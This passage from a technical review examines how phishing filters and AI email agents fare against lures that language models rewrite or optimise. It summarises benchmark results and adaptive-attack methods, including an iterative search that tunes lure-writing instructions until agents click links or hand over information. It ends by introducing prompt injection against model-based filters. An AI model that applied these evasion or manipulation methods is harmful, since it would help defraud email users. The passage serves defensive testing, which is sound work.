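Under the same model, a valid rewrite can score badly. Suppose the new email keeps the login request but replaces the other nine sentences with a payroll story, and each new sentence has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the nine old ones. The similarity between the two emails is about 0.48. A cut-off between 0.48 and 0.995 would accept the harmless email and reject the phishing one.

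A rewritten phishing email can resemble legitimate mail and still be harmful. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that AI-written phishing shares more vocabulary with legitimate mail than older phishing does.

A more targeted check uses a textual entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Testers can check whether each rewrite entails a single statement, such as "the email asks the reader to log in through the link". This would catch the deleted request. It makes more sense than requiring the original and the rewrite to entail each other, which would reject every change of pretext, since nothing about payroll follows from an email about parking. The check is weaker on hints, which a model may not classify as requests, and on long emails, because the standard training data for these models consists mostly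 of short sentence pairs. It also doesn't show whether the request is harmful, since the real facilities office might ask for the same thing.

A language model used as a judge can handle hints and long emails and answer questions about all four parts of the intent. Tóth and colleagues tested part of this task. Two experts labelled the main request in each of 99 emails, a third of them phishing, as following a link, opening an attachment, replying or unclear. Each of five models then labelled every email five times, and its answer counted as correct only if all five labels matched the experts' label.

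| Model | Correct in all five runs | Consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.9% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.6% | 94.3% |

Qwen, a small model, gave consistent answers that were often wrong, so a judge's consistency across repeated runs is weak evidence of its accuracy. Even Gemini, which made two errors in 99, could have a true accuracy as low as about 93%. The categories are also coarse. "Follow the link" fits both a fake login page and a newsletter, so a judge that gets the category right may still miss a change in what the attacker gains. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), which sorts phishing by type of attack, also reports mixed results across models.

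*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* describes a judge that answers yes/no and scaled questions about the features of each AI-written email and combines the answers into one phishing score. This score may work for measuring how suspicious an email looks, but it could be a poor check of intent, because a rewrite could score high for its urgency even if the request is missing. A tester should ask about the action, reader, gain and route separately, and reject the rewrite if any of them has changed.

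It also matters which model judges the paraphrases. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied models that check whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to paraphrase the answers and to decide which paraphrases had kept their meaning. They validated it on a public benchmark of sentence pairs, where its precision was over 90% on highly similar pairs. That is reassuring for light paraphrases, but a judge with high precision can still reject many good ones, and a model may well overlook mistakes in its own paraphrases.

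In a phishing test, overlap between the judge and the filter is probably worse. If both rely on the same language model, a rewrite that looks harmless to the filter will often look harmless to the judge too. The judge then removes it from the test as invalid, and the results leave out a phishing email that the filter missed.

Human raters are the best available reference for the other checks, but their answers depend on how they are asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two texts "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues had participants label each text on its own before showing them other texts next to their originals. For phishing, this would mean first asking raters what the sender wants the reader to do, then showing them the original. Raters also need to see the sender and the link addresses, or be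 told where the links lead, since the text alone may be identical to that of legitimate mail.

Several people should rate each email independently, as the three annotators of *Spanish phishing and legitimate email dataset with technical and psychological annotations* did for persuasion techniques in 1,395 emails. Mixing in some unaltered lures also helps. If raters find no harmful request in 5% of those, they probably also wrongly reject about 5% of the valid rewrites. Raters may not need to be native speakers, at least for simple judgments, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found no effect of English proficiency on whether participants gave the original label.

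### How lost intent changes the miss rate

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 rewrites through a filter and it misses 120 of them, or 12%. Raters then find that 100 of the 1,000 no longer make the harmful request, and that 60 of the 120 misses are among these. If N is the number of rewrites, M the number of misses, and N₀ and M₀ the corresponding numbers for rewrites that lost their intent, the corrected miss rate is:

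**(M − M₀) / (N − N₀) = (120 − 60) / (1,000 − 100) = 60/900 ≈ 6.7%**

The correction is large because the filter let through 60% of the harmless rewrites and only 6.7% of the harmful ones. If it had let both kinds through equally often, removing the harmless ones would not have changed the result.

There is some evidence that harmless rewrites accumulate among the messages detectors miss. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared two detectors on AI-written phishing. Among the messages the first detector caught, those the second missed were 17 to 34 percentage points less likely to contain wording about logins or accounts, depending on which model had written them. The second detector may rely too much on such wording, or some of the missed messages may no longer ask for anything harmful. Only a check of intent can distinguish between these explanations.

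A check that is too strict causes the opposite error. Suppose the tester keeps only 600 of the 900 valid rewrites, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the original's. Rewrites that move far from the original wording are often the ones that get past a filter, so the 300 discarded rewrites might include 50 of the 60 real misses.

| Rewrites counted | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
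| All | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Only those with the harmful request | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Only those that also pass the similarity cut-off | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |

The last figure makes the filter look four times as good as it is.

Morris and colleagues tightened one of the word-swapping attacks by requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and by adding a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose from between 3.0 and 3.4 to about 4, and the attack's success rate on the three review collections fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Many of the earlier successes had clearly changed the meaning. But the ratings cover the texts that passed the cut-offs, so they don't show how many good rewrites the cut-offs removed. Dropping only the word cut-off raised the success rate on one collection from 11% to 53%. A cut-off of 0.98 would be far too strict for whole-email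 rewrites, since almost any free rewrite would fail it.

Having people read all 1,000 rewrites is expensive, but the tester can save money by having them read all 120 misses and a random sample of the 880 flagged rewrites. A sample of 200 would contain about nine harmless ones, which scales up to about 40. Checking only the misses would remove the 60 harmless misses in the example but leave in the 40 harmless rewrites that the filter flagged, for a miss rate of 60/940, or 6.4%. The error is small here but always favours the filter. The raters shouldn't know which rewrites the filter missed, and the tester should set the rules for borderline cases before seeing any verdicts, because a vendor who can declare a miss invalid afterwards has an incentive to do so.

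## Measuring how rewriting changes detection

The simplest way to measure the effect of rewriting is to run a set of lures and their checked rewrites through the same filter and compare the verdicts. In a single-pass test, a language model rewrites each lure once, without feedback from the filter. The published results range from no loss of recall to a filter missing almost three quarters of the messages it had caught before they were rewritten.

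Recall can change only slightly even when rewriting changes many verdicts. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 original lures and 850 of their rewrites. It may have lost 50 lures and gained none, or lost 130 and gained 80. Recall falls by five percentage points either way, but in the second case the verdicts depend much more on wording. Testers should therefore report losses and gains separately. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, compares only these two counts.

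### Ten filters on human-written and model-written mail

Chen and colleagues benchmarked ten filters in their survey. They ran each filter as released on public datasets from the past three years that its developers had not reported using for training. Five come from research papers. SecureNet is a neural text classifier, T5-Phishing is built on a language model, XGBoost classifies emails by writing style, PiMRef checks the claimed sender against a knowledge base, and ScamLLM comes from a study of prompts that get chatbots to write scams. The researchers call the other five "industrial", but none is a large commercial service like Gmail. SpamAssassin, Rspamd and SpamScanner are open-source spam filters, and PhishingV3 and Phishing Email Agent are projects on GitHub.

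The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes both misses and false alarms into account. If TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, FP the number of legitimate emails flagged and TN the number delivered:

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]**

The MCC is 1 for a filter that makes no errors, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. A filter that catches 90 of 100 phishing emails and flags 10 of 100 legitimate ones scores 0.80. The score also depends on the share of messages that are phishing. With the same recall and FPR, this filter would score 0.62 if a tenth of the messages were phishing.

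Nine of the ten filters scored lower on model-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet, the best filter on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, ScamLLM from 0.63 to 0.42, and SpamAssassin from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception was Phishing Email Agent, which rose from 0.22 to 0.27. T5-Phishing and PiMRef scored close to zero on both kinds of mail, so their scores could not fall much.

These drops don't isolate the effect of AI authorship, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human-written and model-written messages come from different datasets. Some of the legitimate mail is model-written too, so extra false alarms could lower a filter's score even if its recall stayed the same.

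The benchmark offers one reason model-written mail may be harder to sort. The researchers scored every message for pairs of persuasion techniques, such as authority combined with scarcity. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pair. In model-written mail, phishing scored higher on only two of the 21 pairs, and the differences were tiny. Legitimate mail scored slightly higher on twelve. Language models had made the phishing more persuasive, but they had often increased the persuasiveness of legitimate mail even more. The score for friendly, likeable wording, for example, rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in legitimate mail. Persuasive language is therefore a much less useful warning sign for a filter when legitimate mail is persuasive too.

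### Changing only the rewriting procedure or only the model

Two further comparisons in the benchmark are more informative because each changes only one thing. In the first, the researchers applied three rewriting procedures to the same 1,600 phishing messages. One mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rules, and the third let a language model rewrite fairly freely as long as it kept names and organisations consistent.

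| Filter | MCC, synonym replacement | MCC, free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Rspamd | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| PiMRef | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SpamScanner | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The three filters that scored highest on synonym replacement did clearly worse on free rewriting, but SpamAssassin's score nearly doubled. ScamLLM fell from third place to eighth and SpamAssassin rose from fifth to third, so a tester who tried only synonym replacement would have ranked ScamLLM above SpamAssassin. Some of the change in MCC could come from the legitimate mail in each set. However, the researchers also compared the verdicts on each phishing message, and the differences between the three procedures were too large to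 be chance.

For the second comparison, six language models wrote lures from the same prompts in the same automated workflow. The table shows the MCC of five of the filters.

| Model that wrote the lures | SecureNet | ScamLLM | PhishingV3 | XGBoost | T5-Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
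| Claude | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.15 |

Changing the model that wrote the lures significantly changed every filter's recall, but not always in the same direction. SecureNet did best on lures from Llama and Ministral, while T5-Phishing did worst on them. PhishingV3's recall was steady across five models, but it caught very few of the lures from DeepSeek.

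On DeepSeek's lures, SecureNet had a recall of 7.4% and XGBoost 87.8%. XGBoost looks far better, yet the two filters have almost the same MCC (0.196 and 0.197). Writing the MCC in terms of recall R, the false-positive rate F, the share of phishing π and the share of all messages flagged q helps to explain this:

**MCC = (R − F) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))], where q = πR + (1 − π)F**

If half the messages were phishing, SecureNet's figures would imply a false positive rate close to zero, and XGBoost's a rate of about 72%. SecureNet would have let nearly everything through, while XGBoost would have flagged nearly everything. XGBoost's developers designed it to recognise the style of AI-written phishing, so it may also have reacted to AI-written text in the legitimate mail.

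The wording of requests also differed across the six models. An instruction to go to a particular page or address appeared in 83.6% of Gemini's lures, compared with 37.1% of GPT-5.4's. The share of lures containing a request to click or open something ranged from 23.0% to 59.5%. A filter that has learned to detect one of these phrasings could easily do well on one model's lures and badly on another's.

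### What the missed lures lacked

To find out why filters miss some lures, Chen and colleagues compared lures that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with lures that only SecureNet caught. They left out DeepSeek's lures because the two groups were too unequal in size. For each of the other five models, the lures that PhishingV3 missed mentioned logins and accounts less often. They were also 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent wording and 17 to 28 points less likely to ask the reader to submit information. A conversational tone made no significant difference.

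The freely rewritten messages showed a similar pattern. Those that SecureNet or PhishingV3 missed were about 15 percentage points less likely to contain urgent wording than those it caught, and more than 30 points less likely to mention logins or ask for information. Instructions to visit a page were about equally common in both groups, which is weak evidence that many of the missed messages could still lead the reader to a harmful page.

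The survey describes these results as associations, not causes. The researchers didn't change one cue at a time, so the filter may have missed messages because of something else that tends to go with calm wording, such as a different pretext. Some of the missed messages may also have lost their harmful request. Oddly, the messages SecureNet missed scored higher for persuasion by scarcity, even though fewer of them used urgent words. These messages may apply pressure in subtler ways, or their persuasion scores may be wrong. To test for a cause, a tester could write pairs of lures that differ in only one cue and count how often the verdict changes.

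### Gmail, Proofpoint and other filters in earlier tests

In 2024, Afane and colleagues used their toned-down rewrites in one of the first broad tests to include commercial filters. They also instructed GPT-4o to make the rewrites get past phishing detectors, and in a second version of the test they gave it three worked examples. Both sets are therefore attempts at evasion rather than ordinary paraphrases, although the model got no feedback from the filters.

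The paper's tables seem to swap phishing and legitimate mail. Only the phishing emails were rewritten, but the tables show the same number of phishing emails caught before and after rewriting, and fewer legitimate emails delivered. For Gmail, the paper reports recall of 98.1% on the originals and 93.3% and 83.0% on the two sets of rewrites. Swapping the classes back gives the following recall on 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection.

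| Filter | Originals | Rewrites | Rewrites with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% |

The last three rows show simple classifiers that the researchers trained on older mail. Every filter lost recall, and the worked examples made the losses much larger. On the collection of scams that promise a fortune, the examples made little difference. Gmail's recall fell from 99.0% to 87.8% without examples and 87.3% with them, and Proofpoint's fell from 99.8% to 93.3% without examples and 94.0% with them. Language models used as filters also missed more of these scams after rewriting. With examples, GPT-4's recall fell from 99.8% to 91.3%, and Gemini's fell from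 96.5% to 77.8%.

These results come from testing 2024 filters on very short emails, at most 350 characters in the Nazario sample. Gmail and Proofpoint have presumably changed a good deal since then, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

The idea of rewording spam to get past a filter is much older than language models. In *So Far, So Good*, an early essay on filters that score individual words, Graham considered it the only trick likely to work but thought it would take spammers too much effort. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught, for about 0.17 cents a message. When the messages kept their original headers, which contain technical information about sender and route, 9.4% of the rewrites got through. Swapping suspicious words for milder ones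 from a list got only 0.4% through.

With most of the headers removed, 73.7% of the rewrites got past SpamAssassin. This figure comes from only 137 messages, and removing the headers had already cut the number of emails SpamAssassin caught from 1,457 to 189 before any rewriting. The test also overstates the effect of rewriting because it includes only messages the filter had caught, so it can't count any that the filter missed before rewriting and would catch afterwards.

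In a small 2026 test at Washington State University, a newer type of filter's recall fell from 99.7% to 88.0% after a language model running on a local computer rewrote the phishing emails once. Liu and Stirewalt describe the test in a poster, *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*. The filter was apparently DistilBERT, a small neural language model, which they had trained on about 82,000 emails. The poster doesn't give the number of rewrites, so the margin of error on the 88.0% is unknown, and it doesn't describe any check that the rewrites were still phishing.

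### Why the results disagree

The CyberCane study points the other way. Hakim and colleagues found no loss of recall for embedding-based filters when language models reworded the phishing.

The type of filter does not seem to explain this. Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning rather than wording, but the word-frequency classifier in the same study held up just as well, and DistilBERT, which also uses embeddings, lost almost 12 points at Washington State. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) compared the two types directly by training both on the same 82,255 emails. On 5,000 machine-generated lures, recall fell from 98.7% to 85.0% for a word-frequency classifier and from 98.8% to 89.0% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT did somewhat better, but the difference between the two was smaller than the drop in either. These lures were new messages, so the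 drop reflects new content as well as new wording.

SpamAssassin is even clearer evidence that the type of filter can't explain the differences between studies, because the same program had very different results. It lost 5 to 19 points of recall in Afane's test on the Nazario emails, and it let through 9% to 74% of the rewrites in Josten and Weis's test. In Chen's benchmark, it did better on free rewrites than on synonym replacement.

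The effect of rewriting also varies among large language models used as detectors. Tóth and colleagues had two models sort emails and their rewrites into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the rewrites than on the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was up to two points more accurate. Given only the subject and body, Gemini labelled far fewer phishing emails as legitimate than Qwen did (33 compared with 1,190), but it labelled more legitimate emails as phishing (398 compared with 29).

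Training data probably explains part of the disagreement. The filters in the Ahmed and Washington State tests were trained on old public collections and may have relied partly on traces of the source that new or rewritten text lacks. Hakim's filters were trained on human-written emails from the same collection that supplied the test. T5-Phishing illustrates the problem. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* reports that what is apparently the same filter identified 98.96% of model-written phishing in its developers' own study, but T5-Phishing's MCC on model-written mail in Chen's benchmark was −0.04.

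In Afane's study, adding model-written phishing to the training data raised the support vector machine's accuracy on rewrites by almost 13 points, to 94.4%. But this test contained only phishing, so a classifier that had become more likely to flag any email would have improved too. Filters trained on older data can still perform well. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* describes one that reached an F1 of 91% on a dataset with 333 model-written lures after training only on older phishing and legitimate mail.

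A filter can also score well because the test lures are easy to detect. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports accuracy of up to 100% on 88 model-written lures. The researchers picked these by hand from about 300 and discarded many of the rest because they didn't convincingly imitate phishing. This is reasonable quality control, but it may also have favoured lures that resemble the phishing the filters were trained on.

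How freely the text was rewritten is the better-supported explanation, because Chen and colleagues varied the rewriting procedure while keeping the source messages the same. It also fits the other studies. Hakim's models produced ordinary paraphrases, while Afane's model rewrote emails to avoid detection and was more successful on the Nazario emails when given examples. Josten and Weis got over 20 times as many messages through with free rewriting as with a word list.

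The filter's threshold also affects how much rewriting reduces recall, which makes losses hard to compare between studies. Suppose that the scores of a set of lures follow a bell curve, and that rewriting lowers every score by half a standard deviation. A filter with a threshold low enough to catch 99.7% of the originals would catch 98.8% of the rewrites, a loss of about one point. With a higher threshold that caught 90% of the originals, it would catch 78% of the rewrites, a loss of twelve points. The drop at Washington State, from 99.7% to 88.0%, was also about twelve points, but on these assumptions it would require a shift in scores about three times as large.

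Low thresholds can also hide a failure completely, as they did with XGBoost's 87.8% recall on DeepSeek's lures. In another example, Ahmed and Pourmoafi tested their two filters on 275 emails that other researchers had altered with automatic word- and character-changing tools. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 64%, mostly because the filters wrongly flagged 70% and 76% of the legitimate emails. They still caught 87% and 91% of the phishing.

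### Which results apply to other filters

There is probably no general figure for how much recall a filter loses to rewriting. The loss depends on the model that writes the lures, the model's instructions, the filter's training data and the filter's threshold, and most published tests vary several of these at once. Rewriting can even increase recall, as the SpamAssassin results show. A claim such as "rewriting reduces detection by 12%" therefore means little unless all four factors are specified.

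The sensitivity to the choice of model and procedure seems much more general. It appeared in Chen's benchmark across filters of very different designs, with the prompts or the source messages held constant. A filter's result against one generator is therefore a poor guide to its result against another. SecureNet's MCC averages 0.38 over the six models, but a tester who used only Llama would have reported 0.64 and one who used only Claude 0.19. Reporting each model's result separately and highlighting the worst is more useful than reporting the average.

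Tests based on synonym replacement are a poor guide to what a language model can do, because Chen's benchmark and Josten and Weis's experiment both showed large differences between replacing words and rewriting freely. These tests are still useful for checking proofs about word swaps.

Hakim's finding that recall held up probably applies to other filters trained on similar mail, as long as the rewrites are ordinary paraphrases. It is weak evidence about how filters would handle a sender who asks for a version that will get through. Even Afane's rewriter, which was given such instructions, made only one attempt at each email and got no feedback on whether it had worked.

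## Testing against a sender who adapts to the filter

A fixed test set shows how a filter handles messages whose writers never saw its verdicts. Real senders can often find out whether a message arrived and revise it if it didn't. A sender who keeps revising is looking for the lowest-scoring rewrite in A(x), but recall on a fixed set measures how well the filter catches a typical one.

Suppose most rewrites of the parking email score between 0.65 and 0.80, and only one in a hundred scores below the 0.60 threshold for blocking. A test with one rewrite per lure would almost certainly count this lure as caught. A sender who could see the scores would keep each change that lowered the score, discard the others, and probably need far fewer than a hundred attempts. A sender who could see only whether each email was blocked would make slower progress, because scores of 0.61 and 0.95 would look the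 same. Even a sender who learns nothing between attempts is more likely to get an email through by making more of them.

Fixed test sets also become outdated. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents. Testing a filter on last year's lures reveals little about how it will perform against a sender who writes a new one each time.

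### From good words to automatic rewriting

Adaptive attacks are about two decades old. Early statistical filters added up the evidence from individual words, so spammers padded their messages with words that are common in legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much padding it took to get spam past two such filters. Without feedback, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could test messages on the filter needed only 30.

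Spammers still use padding, often hidden from the reader. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such phishing emails since April. The visible text offers gift cards or expiring reward points, while the hidden text contains stories or notes about something harmless. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, traces the trick to the early 2000s and says that conventional filters have long been able to expose hidden text, but that AI tools by default treat it the same as visible text.

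Barracuda counted a million emails that it had detected, so the count doesn't show how often hidden padding works. Hidden padding can also give the sender away, since Cisco Talos has found hidden content far more often in spam and other threats than in legitimate mail. Testers should therefore feed the filter complete raw messages, because a test on cleaned-up text can't show whether the padding fools the filter or helps it catch the email.

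Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tries phishing emails on spam filters and automatically rewrites the ones they block. Earlier kits did parts of this. TechRadar reports that SpamGPT checks whether test messages land in the inbox or the spam folder before a campaign starts, and Abnormal AI describes InboxPrime AI, which has a built-in spam check that suggests corrections before anything is sent. These features don't show how often the kits succeed, but with such tools on sale, it is hard to justify a test that gives the sender only one attempt.

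### What the tester has to decide

"Robust to adaptive attack" means little until the tester has described the attacker.

| Decision | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the filter | Knows only that there is one | Knows the model, its instructions and the threshold |
| Attempts per lure | One | Hundreds |
| Feedback | None | The score after each attempt |
| Limits on the text | Must look like ordinary office mail | Anything that keeps the harmful request |

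It is safer to assume that the sender knows how the filter works. A result that depends on secrecy no longer holds once the design leaks, and the tester may not hear about the leak. Senders with no access to the filter can also practise on a substitute, such as InboxPrime's built-in check, and hope that emails that get past it will also get past the real filter.

The number of attempts a test allows should depend on how easily a real sender could make them. A large mail provider may notice and close an account that sends hundreds of similar messages, but someone who can install a copy of the filter can try as often as they like. Reporting the miss rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is more informative than reporting it after a single number of attempts, because two filters with the same recall on the first attempt can differ greatly by the hundredth.

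A tester should assume that the sender can at least find out whether a message was delivered or blocked, since a sender can often open a mailbox with the same provider and check. The filter's scores are usually harder for a sender to obtain, but they are still worth using in a test because they help the tester find failures faster.

The limits on the text matter more here than in a single-pass test, because a search that rewards getting past the filter will drift towards harmless rewrites wherever the intent check is weak. Even a judge that is accurate on ordinary rewrites may make many mistakes on those the search selects.

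### Lures optimised against email agents

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) ran an adaptive test on email agents, which are language models that read a person's mail and act on it. An agent could report, archive, ignore or answer an email, unsubscribe, follow up, click a link or provide information. The researchers scored the action the agent chose and any reply it drafted, without sending anything.

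Their method improves the instructions for writing lures, not the individual lures. In each of up to 25 rounds, one model proposes a small edit to the instructions. A second model uses the edited version to write a fresh batch of emails, about half phishing and half legitimate, and the agent handles them. The edit survives only if it raises this score:

**J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)**

D is the detection rate and C is the compliance rate, the share of phishing emails for which the agent clicked, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. The F₁ term also gives the attacker a small gain when the agent mistreats legitimate mail. Against Qwen3.7-Plus, the best instructions reached D = 0 and C = 0.833. The researchers set F₁ to zero because the agent had flagged nothing, so J = 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.95 out of a possible 1.

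Before each batch, Claude Opus 4.8, which also proposed the edits, judged realism by rating a separate sample of emails from 0 to 1 on plausibility, coherence, naturalness and the absence of artificial tricks. If the average was too low, the edit was rejected. The rules also excluded text that gives the agent orders or imitates system messages, so the lures had to work by persuasion.

None of the four ratings measures whether an email still contains the harmful request. Fixed rules required the writing model to include one in every phishing email, but some of the emails counted as missed may still have been harmless. This problem affects the compliance figures less, because an agent that hands over a password has usually been asked for it.

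All six agents caught every phishing email drawn from public collections and complied with none. Lures written for the test gave different results.

| Agent | Detection, first instructions | Detection, optimised | Compliance, first instructions | Compliance, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
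| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The perfect scores on public mail are less impressive than they look because much of the "phishing" in those old collections is ordinary spam, which an agent can ignore without recognising any fraud.

Each percentage in the table is based on only 11 or 12 phishing emails. The optimised figures also match those from the round selected as best, and the best of up to 25 noisy rounds will look somewhat better for the attacker than it really is. Testing a fresh batch written with the final instructions would avoid this bias. Neither problem could plausibly explain why Qwen went from catching eleven of twelve emails to catching none.

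A filter can withstand an attack optimised against it and still have weaknesses. Gemini caught every lure optimised against Gemini but only 7 of 11 optimised against Qwen, so 25 rounds aimed at Gemini had missed a weakness. A tester who stopped after those rounds would have reported a 100% catch rate. Claude Sonnet 5 caught the lures from all six searches, which is better evidence of robustness than catching those from only one, although a seventh search might still succeed.

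Tan and colleagues also combined what they had learned into one general set of instructions and tested the resulting lures on nine other agents. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max each caught at most one of the 11 lures and complied with between 5 and 10 of them. The other five agents each caught at least ten, but GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, which were among those five, also each reported five of the nine legitimate emails as phishing.

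The study's definition of detection is lenient because it includes archiving, ignoring and unsubscribing as well as reporting. An archived lure may stay where its target can find it, and unsubscribing can mean opening a link that the attacker controls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% for detection on the 12 lures optimised against Qwen, but the published error rates imply that it reported only nine of them as phishing.

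The broad definition affects legitimate mail too. Claude Sonnet 5's final J of 0.067 comes entirely from the F₁ term and implies a precision of about 50%, so about as many legitimate emails as phishing emails got one of the four "safe" actions. An assistant can reasonably archive routine updates, but a filter that removed the same emails would be unusable, so these detection rates can't be used as a filter's recall.

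The study also tested what makes lures hard to catch. Many successful lures presented the request as part of work already under way. When the researchers changed the instructions to use authority and urgency instead, detection rose from 25% to 100% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues had found only an association between calm wording and missed lures. This experiment comes closer to showing a cause because it changed one part of the instructions, although it again used about a dozen lures per agent.

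### One model, ten prompts

A filter built on a language model has a system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much these instructions matter with a benchmark called PhishNChips. The benchmark ran 11 models with 10 prompts each on 2,000 synthetic emails, producing 220,000 verdicts. Half of the emails were phishing and contained real malicious links.

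GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing when its prompt put security first and 97% when its prompt described an efficient executive assistant. The averages over all 11 models show that the security-first prompt also had a downside.

| Prompt | Phishing let through | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

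Changing a filter's prompt can trade misses for false alarms, as moving a threshold does. But it can also increase both, as the efficiency prompt did compared with minimal instructions.

Litvak then wrote prompts that told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With these prompts, GPT-4o-mini initially caught 93.7% of the phishing at an FPR of 3.8%. However, a sender who owns a domain can use it for both the address and the link, as the sender of the parking email did, and 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails used a domain this way.

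| Prompt | Recall, other phishing | Recall, matching domains |
|---|---|---|
| Domain matching | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Domain matching with a warning about deceptive content | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Minimal instructions | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |

These figures are averages over the 11 models. GPT-4o-mini's recall on the 73 emails was 30.1% with domain matching. With minimal instructions, the models did better on these emails than on the rest, so the difficulty came from the instruction to trust a matching domain rather than from the emails themselves.

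This test only approximates an adaptive attack, because nobody revised these 73 emails in response to the filter's verdicts. Any tester can copy it with little effort by working out which signal the filter relies on most and then collecting phishing that looks legitimate by that signal.

The same benchmark made the domain-matching prompts look better on legitimate mail than they are, because the domains matched in 98.4% of it. Colleagues often send links to shared documents or meeting tools on other domains. On 100 extra legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

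Litvak also concludes that narrow instructions can make already good models worse, citing Claude Haiku 4.5, whose recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4% with domain matching. The example is doubtful because the false positive rate also fell, from 81.2% to about 2.6%, and most operators would accept the lower recall in exchange.

A repaired prompt let the models block an email even when its domains matched, if something else looked wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, recall on the 73 emails rose from 30.1% to 76.7%, while the false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 8.2%. For Claude Haiku, recall rose from 63.0% to 95.9%, but the false positive rate rose from about 2.6% to 67.6%, meaning the filter blocked about two-thirds of legitimate emails.

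Finally, Litvak reran ten of the 73 emails that had got past three models despite the repair. They got through in 25 of the 30 cases, which Litvak reads as evidence that no prompt can close the gap without outside information, such as the age of a domain. That may be right, but the emails were chosen because these models had missed them, so most were bound to get through again. The other five verdicts changed even though the model names, the prompt and the emails were the same, and Litvak had set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. A single run is evidently not enough to establish a language model's verdict on a borderline email.

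### Instructions to the filter, rewording and translation

A language model receives the email and the operator's instructions as one stream of text, so an attacker can put sentences in the email meant for the filter, not the reader. This is called prompt injection. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three models against prompt injection, rewording and translation. The table gives the share of phishing emails each model missed.

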